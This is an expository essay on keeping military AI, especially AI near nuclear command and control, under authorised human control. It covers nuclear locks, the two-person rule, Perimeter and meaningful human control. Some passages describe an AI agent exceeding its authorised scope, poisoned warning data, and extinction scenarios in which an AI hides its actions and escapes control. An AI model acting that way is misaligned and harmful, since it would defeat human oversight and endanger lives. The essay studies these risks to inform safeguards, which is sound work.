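# Preventing rogue or unauthorised military AI where human survival is at stake: safeguards, arms control and their limits

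## What counts as rogue or unauthorised use of AI, and where survival is at stake

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, plan supplies, guide weapons and find targets. Preventing its rogue or unauthorised use means keeping those systems, and the weapons connected to them, under the control of people with the authority to command them and within the limits those people have set. Nuclear-armed states have worried since the Cold War about a launch that nobody in authority ordered, and much of the thinking about military AI draws on that experience. Nuclear weapons are also the main reason this is a question of human survival, but cyber operations, biological weapons and large autonomous forces are reasons too.

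Unauthorised use occurs when a person uses a weapon or AI system without the authority to order its use. A rogue AI action is one that no human ordered and that falls outside the AI system's authorised scope. An ordinary software fault can cause a rogue action, so the term does not imply malice.

A system's authorised scope is the set of tasks, targets, networks and powers that its operators have permitted it. This matters most for agents, which are AI systems that plan and take actions through tools or networks rather than only answer questions. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the research organisation Apollo Research, distinguish between a system's affordances (the resources and opportunities its surroundings offer) and its permissions (what its operators have authorised). An agent's connection to a military network may give it the affordance of reaching a server that it has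 no permission to touch. A US Senate bill that they cite uses a slightly different test, and counts it as loss of control when a system "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators". Intention is harder to establish than permission because operators rarely write down everything they intend. An agent may, for instance, hold a valid password that its owners never meant it to use.

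### How a nuclear decision runs

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of sensors, people, links and procedures a state uses to send warnings and orders to its nuclear forces. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) cites an estimate that NC3 in the United States comprises 204 separate ground, space and airborne systems.

A decision to retaliate would start with satellites and radars that look for launches. Analysts judge whether a signal is an attack, where it is heading and how large it is. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), if the warning looks real, the President joins an emergency conference with the Secretary of Defense and military advisers. The President alone can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. The advisers must then transmit the order to the crews of bombers, submarines and missile silos, who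 carry it out. Coded locks and authentication procedures guard the last steps. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) puts the traditional time for checking a warning and choosing a response at roughly 15 to 30 minutes.

Other states arrange the chain differently. In China, operational authority rests with the chairman of the Central Military Commission. Britain keeps its nuclear weapons only at sea, and *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) notes that its NC3 supports no conventional operations. That separation removes one source of confusion that other nuclear powers face.

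*AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (Saltini, 2023) describes how the United States and the Soviet Union began automating this chain decades ago. They automated missile guidance, the planning behind launch orders and parts of early warning, the last partly to give officials more time to think. Both learned that automated warning produced false alarms, and both kept people to check it. These older systems follow rules written by programmers, and they handle predictable inputs well but unexpected ones badly. Saltini counts them as AI, and by that definition the nuclear powers already have AI in NC3. They have little in common with today's large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and whose reasoning even their makers struggle to trace.

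Her survey of the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty found interest in AI at nearly every link. French official documents mention early warning and information processing, American ones mention decision support and protecting communications, and Chinese ones mention missile guidance. For Russia she had only the views of experts, some of whom discuss using AI to plan retaliation and, potentially, to transmit launch orders semi-automatically. Most of this evidence shows stated interest rather than working systems, and secrecy hides which algorithms any state means to install. *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025) extends the list to conventional weapons that could threaten nuclear forces. For instance, AI that helps to track mobile missile launchers may make their owner fear losing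 them in a crisis and readier to fire first.

### Four failures that need different safeguards

A person without authority can take over an AI system. Maas and colleagues consider terrorists who seize a state's drone swarm through a cyberattack. The drones work as their makers intended and obey whoever holds the controls. The remedy is to control access through credentials, codes, and custody of both the hardware and the model weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained AI model. Training the model to follow instructions more faithfully would not help, because the instructions would come from the wrong people.

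An AI system can also exceed its authorised scope with no intruder present. For example, a signals unit might tell an agent to repair a failing military network, with permission to diagnose faults and reroute ordinary traffic. The agent might clear the fault by shutting down a relay that also carries messages to missile crews. Its users would all be authorised and its credentials valid, so access codes would not stop it. Useful safeguards in this case would limit what the agent can reach, monitor its actions and let someone halt it. Stix and colleagues distinguish two causes: misalignment, in which the system pursues something other than what its designers meant, and malfunction. They argue that malfunctions would still occasionally occur even if researchers solved misalignment completely, which is a good reason not to rely solely on better training.

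An adversary can also corrupt or deceive a system without touching its controls. An attacker might tamper with the data that feeds an early-warning model so that it reports missiles where there are none. The model would still be working within its scope and under its authorised operators, but from false data. To guard against this, a state needs protected inputs and a second source of warning that does not share them. Participants in the tabletop exercises that Saltini reports asked for a separate warning system that did not draw on the same AI data sources. The attacker need not be the country that the false warning points to. Strategists use the term "catalytic escalation" for cases where a third party provokes two others into nuclear war.

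A reckless use of AI is not unauthorised if a lawful authority approves it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020) states that the President does not need the agreement of military advisers or Congress to order a launch. A President who ordered one on the strength of an AI-written assessment that nobody had checked would be acting with full authority. So would a government that chose to automate part of its deterrent, as the Soviet Union did late in the Cold War with Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand. Maas and colleagues describe a system that, once switched on in a crisis, would launch the Soviet arsenal more or less automatically if its sensors detected a nuclear attack and it lost contact with the Kremlin, with only a few human operators involved. Code locks cannot prevent authorised uses like these, because the people who approve them hold the codes. Restraint has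 to come from law, from review before a system enters service, from a requirement for a second person's consent, or from agreements with rivals.

Honest error is most similar to this last case. In 1983 Soviet early-warning satellites falsely reported an American missile attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false. Nobody had tampered with the satellites, and they were doing their assigned job. If anyone was at fault, it was whoever had approved a warning system with that weakness for that job.

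These cases can overlap. A deceived agent may exceed its scope, and a lawful but careless approval may let an intruder in. The usual vocabulary of nuclear strategy classifies wars by what the launching side intended, so it does not separate the cases well. In the typology that Maas and colleagues adopt, "inadvertent escalation" means using nuclear weapons by mistake because of incorrect information. That information might come from a sabotaged sensor or from a poor one that a ministry bought in good faith, and a safeguard against sabotage would not prevent the second problem.

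### Where survival is at stake

Analysts disagree mostly about the risk of human extinction, which is a different outcome from killing a great many people. Maas and colleagues define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least one million people, within minutes to several years, across several regions of the world. Nuclear war would easily meet that definition. The American war plan of 1962 would have killed an estimated 285 million people in the targeted countries, and Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on such plans, later recalled projections of up to 600 million deaths worldwide. Those figures leave out nuclear winter, the cooling that would follow if smoke from burning cities blocked sunlight. One estimate is that a limited nuclear exchange would cut American and Chinese corn and wheat production by about 20 to 40% over the first five years and put as many as two billion people at risk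 of starvation. Some scientists dispute the climate models behind such estimates.

Even so, nuclear war would probably leave survivors, according to a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute with a long record in nuclear strategy. Michael Vermeer, who led the three-person team, describes the study in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove it. They assumed that an AI system had gained the power to launch all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. They found that people live too far apart for the explosions to reach everyone, that the fires would throw up less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and that there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland.

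Pathogens worried the team more. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But a combination of engineered pathogens could probably come close to complete lethality, and the main obstacle would then be communities that isolated themselves. The team also found that a few hundred megatons of industrial gases, far more potent than carbon dioxide, could cause extinction by warming the climate. In every scenario, the AI system would need an objective of causing extinction, control of the key physical systems, the ability to win human help and hide its actions, and the capacity to keep operating after human society collapsed. Vermeer writes that none of the scenarios could happen by accident.

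That reassurance applies only to extinction. An accidental nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people without any machine aiming to kill everyone. Some scholars also argue that even if humanity survived the first years, a shattered civilisation might later dwindle to extinction or recover into something much worse.

The Existential Risk Observatory objects to RAND's study from the opposite side. Its reply, *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, argues that once humans have lost control to an AI system, extinction becomes easy even with low technology, because the system could order part of the population to kill the rest and would face no deadline. This explains why losing control would be so grave, but it assumes that humans have already lost control, which RAND's team counts as a hurdle, and doesn't show that this is likely.

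On RAND's analysis, biological weapons are the clearest path to human extinction. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that existing models already make the use of these weapons more likely.

A lethal autonomous weapons system selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. Used in large numbers, such systems might cause mass casualties. Maas and colleagues examine an estimate by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, who puts the price of a small anti-personnel drone as low as $100. If half the drones succeed, causing 100,000 casualties would take 200,000 drones costing $20 million, or $40 million if that figure is doubled to cover delivery. A million casualties would cost $400 million, which many states could afford. Maas and colleagues still judge such swarms unlikely to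 cause a global catastrophe in the near term, because producing and delivering that many drones is harder than paying for them. They rely partly on a 2019 forecast that the whole world would buy about 2,000 attack drones in the following decade. That forecast now looks too low, since Iran alone fired thousands of drones and missiles in the Iran war of 2026, according to AI Frontiers. Their conclusion may still hold, but by a smaller margin. They also leave open the use of drones to deliver chemical or biological agents, where the toll would depend on the agent.

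Cyber operations against nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) are as serious as the war they might set off, even if they kill no one directly. An intrusion could blind a warning system or leave leaders unsure whether their forces will respond, and the victim may be unable to tell quickly who did it. The intruder may not even have meant to affect nuclear forces. If conventional and nuclear units share a network, an attack on the conventional side can look like the start of a disarming strike.

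### The argument over delegation

Public worry tends to focus on a machine that decides to launch nuclear weapons. A King's College London study added to this worry in early 2026 by reporting that language models resorted to nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. AI Frontiers argues that no government is likely to give a machine that decision, now or later, because nobody has training data from a nuclear war and adversaries could manipulate the system's inputs. It also argues that AI is useful for fast, repeated searches for moving targets, while nuclear weapons are meant for large targets that planners have mostly chosen in advance.

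The political argument is the strongest. Leaders do not give up the most important decision of their lives, and authoritarian leaders are the least likely to do so. A review of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions. Published requests may not show the most secret programmes, but the finding is consistent with a leadership that wants tighter control from Beijing. Perimeter is a precedent against this argument, because it shows that a government afraid of losing its leaders in a first strike will delegate a good deal of control, although even the Soviet Union kept a few people in the system.

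For the sceptics, the real danger is arms racing, misjudgement and speed. AI Frontiers points to manoeuvring hypersonic weapons, which rely on AI-enabled guidance and, by its account, leave less than ten minutes for a decision. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) similarly finds that present systems affect stability mainly through perception and decision-making, and much less through autonomous action. It gives the example of a conventional strike on a command post or sensor that the other side interprets as an attempt to cripple its nuclear forces. An AI targeting aid could propose such a strike for sound conventional reasons.

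This makes the claim about delegation less reassuring. Only one link in the chain has the authority to launch, but an AI system at any other link can cause a human with full authority to order a launch using the correct codes. It can report a nonexistent attack at the sensors, give a leader a confident assessment that leaves out the doubts, or disrupt communications and so convince commanders that a strike has begun. Systems outside NC3 can have the same effect, and Maas and colleagues draw attention to electrical grids and the computers that supply intelligence.

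Much of this fits the argument in AI Frontiers, half of which is about misjudgement. AI Frontiers says less about an agent that acts outside its scope in a network close to nuclear forces, where no leader chose to delegate anything. It also goes too far in dismissing measures to keep AI away from nuclear weapons as symbolic. A rule that only humans may order a launch has few drawbacks and rules out the automated launch that Perimeter made possible, though it would not have stopped the agent that shut down the relay.

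## How nuclear weapons are guarded against unauthorised use

Nuclear-armed states want both positive control, the assurance that a weapon will work when properly ordered, and negative control, the assurance that nobody will use it without a proper order. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study of American nuclear command, calls this pair the "always/never rule". The political scientist Peter Feaver, cited in *The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019), calls it a dilemma because the two aims conflict. If a missile needs a code from headquarters, a rogue crew cannot fire it, but neither can a loyal crew once an attack has destroyed headquarters. Giving crews the code in advance avoids this problem, but then the lock no longer stops a rogue crew.

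In the 1950s the United States leaned heavily towards positive control. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a history of American launch authority, describes how President Eisenhower gave some commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons. In 1956 he let air defence forces use them against bombers attacking the country. By 1959 certain commanders could also answer a major attack with nuclear weapons if they had no time or no means to reach the president. McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security adviser, warned in 1961 that a subordinate facing a large Russian military action could start a thermonuclear war on his own initiative. Standing orders of the period called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. President Johnson cut these orders back in 1968, and the last known advance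 authority ended in 1992.

Faster communications and better early warning made part of that retreat possible, because a president could reach the forces in time, so commanders had less need for permission in advance. A state can therefore ease the conflict between the two kinds of control by spending on communications.

### From a president's order to a launch

The United States uses authenticating codes to show that an order comes from someone entitled to give it, and enabling codes to unlock the missiles and warheads. The president carries only an authenticating code, printed on a plastic card known as the "biscuit". An officer at the Pentagon's command centre issues a challenge, and the president answers from the card. The centre's staff then convert the order into a message of about 150 characters that contains the strike plan, the launch time, more authenticating codes and the enabling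 codes.

The crews who receive the message open a locked safe, take out a sealed card called an authenticator, and compare the codes on it with those in the message. Someone who broke into the communications network and sent a false order would fail at this step unless they also knew the codes on the sealed cards.

The two-person rule requires two people to act together at any step that involves a nuclear weapon, but states apply it in different ways, according to Lewis and Tertrais. Two officers may each have to turn a key or enter half of a code, or a second official may have to be present to verify what the first one does. Some states may also send separate orders to the units that hold the launchers and the units that hold the warheads. Each arrangement is meant to divide the physical ability to launch among several people, because those who have that ability rank far below those with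 the legal authority. On an American submarine, the captain and the executive officer each know one of the two combinations to the safe that holds the firing key, and four officers take part in a launch. The rule fails if the officers conspire or if one of them coerces the rest.

Launching land-based missiles also requires a second crew to agree. Knight-Boyle describes a squadron of 50 missiles under five crews of two officers each, in which the missiles launch if any two crews turn their keys. One rogue crew cannot launch them alone, but a valid order would still be carried out if the other three crews, six of the ten officers, refused it.

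Planners might accept such a low threshold because it makes a squadron more likely to be able to fire after an attack. Suppose that each crew has an even chance of surviving. If there were only two crews and both had to vote, the squadron could fire 25% of the time. With five crews, any two of which are enough, it could fire about 81% of the time. But negative control is weaker, because five crews make ten possible pairs that could launch wrongly, instead of one. Lewis and Tertrais note that in some circumstances a single crew can launch up to 50 missiles, which weakens negative control further.

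The armed forces screen the people who hold these positions as well. The American Personnel Reliability Program checks the health, conduct and judgement of those who work with nuclear weapons, and commanders can remove anyone who falls short. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported one such case at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota, where three members of a missile crew fell asleep while they had classified launch code devices. The Air Force decertified all three. No harm followed, because the devices were under lock and their codes had been replaced by newer ones. Screening is hardest to apply to the most senior commanders. A general who served under Thomas Power, head of the Strategic Air Command (SAC) around 1960, later recalled worrying that Power was unstable and had the means to launch the force himself.

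### Locks inside the weapon

A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from being armed without the right code. The earliest were mechanical combination locks with three digits. Later models are electronic and take six or twelve digits. The same lock can accept different codes for arming the weapon, training and disabling the weapon permanently. Very little is public about how PALs work inside.

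After too many wrong codes, the lock disables the weapon, which then has to go back to the factory. If a six-digit lock allowed ten attempts, someone guessing at random would have one chance in 100,000. A thief would have a better chance by wiring around the lock, as with a car's ignition. Weapons designers at the Livermore laboratory began working on this problem in 1961. They could not make the lock indestructible, so they aimed to make the weapon useless to anyone who tampered with the lock. In newer weapons they buried it deep in the mechanism, where trying to bypass it does damage that only the factory can repair.

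An environmental sensing device keeps the arming circuits open until the weapon has gone through the motions of real use, even if someone has entered the correct code. For a missile warhead, those motions are strong acceleration, then free fall, then deceleration, so a thief who stole the warhead and knew the code would still need the missile to arm it.

The sensing devices met resentment at first. Staff at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for much of the non-nuclear engineering, presented them to the military as "goofproofers", and Air Force officers replied that they had no "goof off" personnel. William Stevens, who worked on weapon safety at Sandia, describes the exchange in a history that the National Security Archive (2022) obtained and published.

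### How the locks came about

Work on permissive action links (PALs) began more because of worries about allies than about American officers. When members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured NATO bases around 1960, they found aircraft on the runway carrying armed American nuclear weapons, with German or Turkish pilots in the cockpit. The only sign of American control was one young sentry with a carbine. The committee asked whether the United States had legally "lost possession" of these weapons, according to a National Security Archive text reposted in OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*. It is unclear who first thought of a coded lock. The committee claimed the idea, but Citizendium's *Permissive Action Link* cites evidence that Fred Iklé of the RAND Corporation had it in 1957 or 1958.

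The services were reluctant to accept the locks. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness, and they put readiness first. The word "permissive" was itself a concession, replacing an earlier word that sounded more like a prohibition. President Kennedy nonetheless ordered the locks for American weapons in NATO countries in June 1962, and in March 1963 the National Security Council memorandum *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* put the programme ahead of almost everything else. A gain in positive control finally persuaded the military. With locks fitted, commanders could scatter weapons widely in a crisis, making them harder for an enemy to destroy, and still keep control of them.

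But deployment was slow. In 1974, during a confrontation between two NATO members, the Secretary of Defense learned that many tactical weapons in the region had no PALs. In 1981, about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had only mechanical locks.

The Navy held out longest against locks that require a code from outside the crew, because submarines are hard to reach by radio and a crew that never received its code could not retaliate. American submarines got such locks only around 1997. Until then, crews were physically able to launch without a code, and only procedure and the need for many people to take part prevented it. These safeguards had gaps. Stevens recounts a safety review of the Polaris A-3 missile which found that a knowledgeable crew member could cause a launch by tampering with metal shields around sensitive circuits. The Navy had to spend millions of dollars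 on changes.

### The dispute over eight zeros

Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, claimed that the code to unlock the land-based missile was 00000000 until 1977 and that every crew knew it. In 2014 the military told Congress that nobody had ever used such a code to enable a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

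Blair (2015) replied with Air Force documents. The 1973 manual gives eight zeros as the normal setting of the unlocking panel, and the launch checklist has no step for entering anything else before a crew member turns the switch. The 1978 manual has such a step. The normal setting alone proves little, because the 1978 manual also gives one that was not the real code. The missing step is better evidence, though separate secret instructions might have included it.

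Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977 records a programme to remove the enabling code from the launch control centres, so that crews would receive it only with an order. Until then the crews had the code, whatever its digits were, so the lock did almost nothing to restrain the people most able to misuse the weapons.

The change came about because SAC wanted to employ fewer crews and let one officer sleep during a shift, which would leave only one person awake at the controls. A real lock was meant to compensate for relaxing the two-person rule. Blair adds that crews had already been sleeping on duty for years in breach of that rule, and that the Air Force knew and did nothing about it. If he is right, for much of that time anyone at the controls could open the lock, and often only one person was awake there.

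### Other nuclear-armed states

There is little public evidence about other countries. Lewis and Tertrais list only the United States, Russia, France and Pakistan as known to have enabling codes. The other five nuclear-armed states may have them in secret or rely on procedure and custody instead.

In Russia, the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff prepare the authorisation together. The president and the defence minister each have a briefcase for sending it, and the chief of the General Staff probably does too, but the General Staff holds the launch codes. Blair wrote that Soviet political leaders had the right to use nuclear weapons, while the General Staff and the service commanders together had the ability. Lewis and Tertrais cannot tell whether the defence minister or the chief of the General Staff could block a president today. If either can, Russia has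 a check on a reckless leader that the United States lacks. They believe Russia inherited strict Soviet controls, with no authority to launch given in advance outside the Perimeter system. In a 1971 agreement, Moscow and Washington each committed to maintain and improve their own safeguards.

In Britain only the prime minister can authorise nuclear use, and two Cabinet Office officials, one military and one civilian, must be available to authenticate the order. France has had more reason to worry about its own officers. During the generals' revolt against President de Gaulle in the early 1960s, the government reportedly ordered a nuclear device in Algeria to be detonated so that the rebels could not take it, which suggests that it did not trust its locks to prevent unauthorised use.

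### What failed at Goldsboro

On 24 January 1961 an American B-52 bomber broke up in the air near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two Mk 39 hydrogen bombs fell from it. Each had a yield of about four megatons, which the Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013) puts at 260 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The accident bears on unauthorised use because it tested several safeguards at once. Three years earlier the Joint Chiefs had called the risk of accidental detonation in weapons of this kind a "negligible factor", citing four separate control mechanisms.

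The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) summarises the Sandia investigators' report on what happened. As the aircraft broke up, the cords attached to one bomb pulled out its safety pins, as they would in a deliberate release. That started its power supply. The parachute opened, the timer ran, and the bomb went through nearly the whole arming sequence before it landed intact. An arm/safe switch, still set to "safe", stopped it from exploding.

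The other bomb's parachute did not open, so the timer never started the high-voltage battery. Hitting the ground turned the bomb's arm/safe switch to "armed" but also broke the contacts inside the switch, which had to be intact for the bomb to explode.

The switch worked on the bomb that came closest to exploding, but this did not reassure Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapon safety at Sandia. In a 1969 assessment quoted in Vermont Public's *Document Sheds New Light On The Time The U.S. Almost Nuked Itself* (2013), he wrote that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had stood between the United States and a catastrophe. His worry was well founded, since switches of the same type had failed in other incidents and the crash had moved the second bomb's switch to "armed". The other mechanisms had failed together because they all responded to the motions of a bomb leaving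 an aircraft, which the aircraft's break-up reproduced. Sensing devices can fail in this way whenever an accident resembles normal use.

In October 1961, nine months after the accident, Sandia recommended a two-person rule for access to weapons and coded controls against unauthorised use. Bombers also received a second switch, mounted apart from the existing one, which another crew member had to use to confirm the intention to release a bomb. In newer American weapons, the chance that a crash or fire causes a nuclear detonation must be below one in a million. Designers meet this requirement with two barriers called strong links, each of which should fail less than once in 1,000 accidents. One unlocks only when it receives a specific coded input from an operator, and the other only when the weapon follows the correct flight path.

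### When two checks fail together

The one-in-a-million figure comes from multiplying 1/1,000 by 1/1,000. This is valid only if the two links fail independently, which is why designers made them respond to such different things. A common-cause failure is a single fault that defeats several safeguards thought to be independent. Even a small share of such faults makes the combined probability of failure much higher.

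Let each check fail with probability *p*, and let a fraction *b* of those failures come from a cause that defeats both checks. Both then fail with probability

*bp* + (1 − *b*)²*p*²

If two checks each fail once in 1,000 uses and their failures never share a cause, both fail together by coincidence once in a million uses. If one failure in ten has a cause that affects both checks, shared causes make both fail once in 10,000 uses, and coincidence adds less than one in a million. Both checks then fail together about once in 10,000 uses, roughly a hundred times as often as without shared causes.

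Adding a third check with the same weakness hardly helps. Three independent checks would all fail together once in a billion times, but the shared cause still makes all three fail about once in 10,000. Making the shared cause rarer helps much more. If it accounts for one in a hundred of each check's failures, two checks fail together about once in 91,000 times.

This is a reason to be cautious about assurances like the one in F.E. Warren Air Force Base's *The myth of the big red button*, where an Air Force captain says that the Minuteman system has no single points of failure. He may be right about the components, but a shared cause of failure can lie outside them, in a crash, a bad maintenance procedure or a habit of sleeping on duty. The true value of *b* is also hard to determine. In the mid-1970s Sandia's experts concluded that they could not predict how likely the weapons then in service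 were to detonate in certain kinds of accident.

The American early warning system is designed to use independent sources. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a launch, and ground radars then detect the missile in flight. A fault that causes a false reading in one is unlikely to affect the other. However, Knight-Boyle notes that a radar might not detect a missile until about ten minutes after launch, and that a president under pressure could decide how to respond before then.

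Suppose two officers judge whether a warning of attack is real, one from satellite data and the other from radar, and each wrongly confirms one false alarm in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both confirm the same false alarm one time in a million. Now suppose both officers receive the same AI system's assessment of all the data, and it is wrong but convincing for one false alarm in 1,000. If both always accept it, they confirm one false alarm in 1,000, and the second officer adds no protection. If each independently rejects half of the wrong assessments, both are fooled by one false alarm in 4,000. To get back to one in a million, each would have to independently reject about 97% of the wrong assessments.

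These numbers are illustrative, and they don't show that AI makes warning worse. Two tired officers with the same training may already share many of their errors. If they are jointly wrong once in 10,000 false alarms, an AI assessment that misled them only once in 100,000 would be an improvement. But it would be a mistake to count the two officers as independent checks. To make them more independent, one officer could work from the sensor data without seeing the assessment.

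### An authorised leader and a false picture

Codes, sealed cards and votes confirm that an order came from the president, but not that it is wise. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* (2017) argues that the American system's designers meant to remove obstacles to a president's order and did not try to build in deliberation.

Former officials think a president is very unlikely to launch nuclear weapons on a whim. General Robert Kehler, who once led US Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that it was "the most unlikely of the most unlikely scenarios". A president who wanted to strike without warning would still have to go through a command centre, where no one would be under the time pressure of an incoming attack. Military lawyers also review the prepared strike options in advance. These steps give people a chance to object, but no adviser can veto the president's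 decision.

Requiring a second person's consent would close part of this gap. The usual objection is that this could take too long, since a president might have less than ten minutes to respond to an attack. The Union of Concerned Scientists replies that such cases are exceptions and that most decisions would leave time to involve several people. That reply is convincing for a first strike, where the United States chooses the timing, but weaker for retaliation. The historian of nuclear secrecy Wellerstein (2020) finds only a few serious proposals for changing who holds the authority, and little systematic study of them.

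The locks on nuclear weapons cannot prevent a launch that a president orders after believing a false warning of attack. Longer codes or more keys would make no difference, because the error happens before anyone uses a code.

### What carries over to AI

PALs are effective partly because a warhead is a physical object. Only a few factories can repair one that has disabled itself, and its owner can count the warheads and notice if one is missing. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Minot Airmen Update ICBM Launch Codes* describes how airmen change the Minuteman codes by going to each launch site, a job that can take up to 20 hours. An AI model's weights are a file, which a thief can copy without removing the original, so the owner may never notice. A limit on wrong code entries would also achieve little, because a thief who locked one copy could try again on another.

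Sensing devices are much less effective at protecting software, for a similar reason. A thief cannot easily fake a rocket's acceleration, but a program receives information about its surroundings as data, which an intruder may be able to forge.

The lesson of the Minuteman panels applies better to AI. A code restrains its user only if someone else holds it until it is needed. The operators of an AI agent could keep the credentials for its most dangerous actions outside every network it can reach, and issue them for one task at a time. Requiring two approvals also carries over if the approvers are really different. Two copies of the same model have the same training and flaws, so nearly all their failures would have a shared cause.

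The existing locks also protect against AI systems directly. Like a rogue officer, a rogue AI agent could not arm a locked warhead without the enabling code. But it might find the code on a network, or persuade a crew that a forged order was genuine. The US Congress addressed part of this risk in its defence act for 2025, which, according to Hays, states as policy that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the validation of messages from command authorities.

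## Human control of decisions that AI informs

Governments promise human control partly because codes and locks cannot stop a leader who acts on bad information. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The American and Chinese presidents jointly affirmed this in 2024. A state that keeps this promise will not let a machine launch nuclear weapons by itself, but it may still let machines supply nearly all the information the human decision-maker relies on.

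People usually describe human control by a person's place in a "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. A person is in the loop if the system cannot act until they approve the particular action. A person is on the loop if the system acts by itself while they watch and can stop it. People are out of the loop if the system acts without approval and nobody can step in before the action takes effect. For example, an air-defence gun could wait for an operator to approve each shot, fire unless the operator stops it, or fire at anything that matches its settings once someone has switched it on.

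These terms work less well for machines that advise than for machines that act. A leader who receives advice is always in the loop, because nothing happens until the leader gives an order. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, shows how little this guarantees by imagining a chain of software that begins with satellite and radar data and ends with a confident recommendation to a national leader, with no people in between. The leader still makes the decision, but has only the information the software provides. Lin adds that official promises leave the extent of the loop unclear. It certainly includes the decision to launch, but it may not include assessing early warnings or choosing which targets to recommend.

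Meaningful human control is a stricter standard, which requires that the person with authority over a use of force also has the information, time and power to refuse. Experts disagree about exactly what it means, and some prefer the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". Lin accepts that neither phrase has a firm definition but finds both more useful than "in the loop" because they make officials think about what the human is there to do.

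### Three decisions with a human in charge

Suppose an officer at a warning centre receives an AI assessment that a missile attack is under way and has 30 seconds to approve it. The officer is in the loop and free to refuse, but whether this amounts to control depends on what the officer knew beforehand. If the officer has spent the past ten minutes watching the radar data, 30 seconds might be enough to notice that the assessment doesn't fit. An officer who has only the assessment would gain little from an extra hour, because there would be nothing to compare it with.

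A more senior person may also have made the important choice already. Israel's army has used an AI tool called Lavender in Gaza to recommend people as targets. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike were probably wrong. By their account, the army's use of Lavender reflected how much confidence in a target its commanders chose to require. If so, much of the human judgement went into setting that threshold, and each later approval mostly applied it.

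AI can also reduce the number of people who might catch a mistake. With the Maven Smart System, an American tool for finding targets, 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps could match a targeting cell from the Iraq war that needed more than 2,000 support staff. The larger staff was slow and expensive, but many of its members could have noticed an error.

A leader who chooses among options that an AI system has filtered doesn't know what is missing, even with hours to decide and the freedom to reject them all. If the software starts with 40 possible responses and removes 36, those 36 might include waiting another hour or sending the rival a private message.

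Human staff filter options too, and American presidents have long relied on strike plans that officers prepared in advance. But a president can ask an officer why a plan is missing. Lin explains that people generally cannot turn what an advanced machine-learning system has learned into understandable rules, so there may be no reliable way to find out why a model left a plan out. To reduce this risk, a separate staff could draw up its own list without seeing the model's, or a rule could require the list to always include the option of waiting. Both are practical when a leader has hours, but a separate list would be hard to produce in ten minutes.

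Perimeter, a Soviet retaliation system that entered service in the mid-1980s, allowed leaders to authorise a response in advance. By most accounts, once they had activated it, a duty crew in a deep bunker would wait for signs of both nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and a loss of contact with the high command. The crew would then fire special rockets that flew across the country and radioed launch orders to the surviving missiles.

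The leaders who activated Perimeter would have had the power to refuse and perhaps plenty of time to decide, but they could only have guessed at the situation at launch. The crew would have known slightly more, but its orders might have left it little to decide. Perimeter therefore had a human in the loop at the end, but it could have started a retaliation that no one with both full authority and current information had chosen.

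A single accidental nuclear explosion or terrorist bomb in Moscow might also have produced both signs at once, by registering on the instruments and cutting off the high command. The only remaining safeguard would have been that the leaders had to activate the system first, which they were most likely to do in a crisis.

There is a serious argument for Perimeter. It waited for actual explosions, which are much stronger evidence of an attack than a satellite warning. Leaders who trusted it also had less reason to launch on a doubtful warning, because they knew retaliation would follow even if they died. It could therefore give a living leader more time, while increasing the risk after the leader's death, when nobody could correct a mistake.

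President Eisenhower's advance permissions served a similar purpose, but they left the final judgement to a commander, who might recognise a situation that the president had not foreseen. The officers in Perimeter's bunker might also have recognised such a situation. A government that replaced them with an AI model would lose this last chance for human judgement.

### Two alarms that people rejected

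On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which watches for attacks on the United States and Canada, showed a large Soviet missile attack. Someone had loaded a training tape into a computer in live use. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles, and concluded within minutes that the alarm was false.

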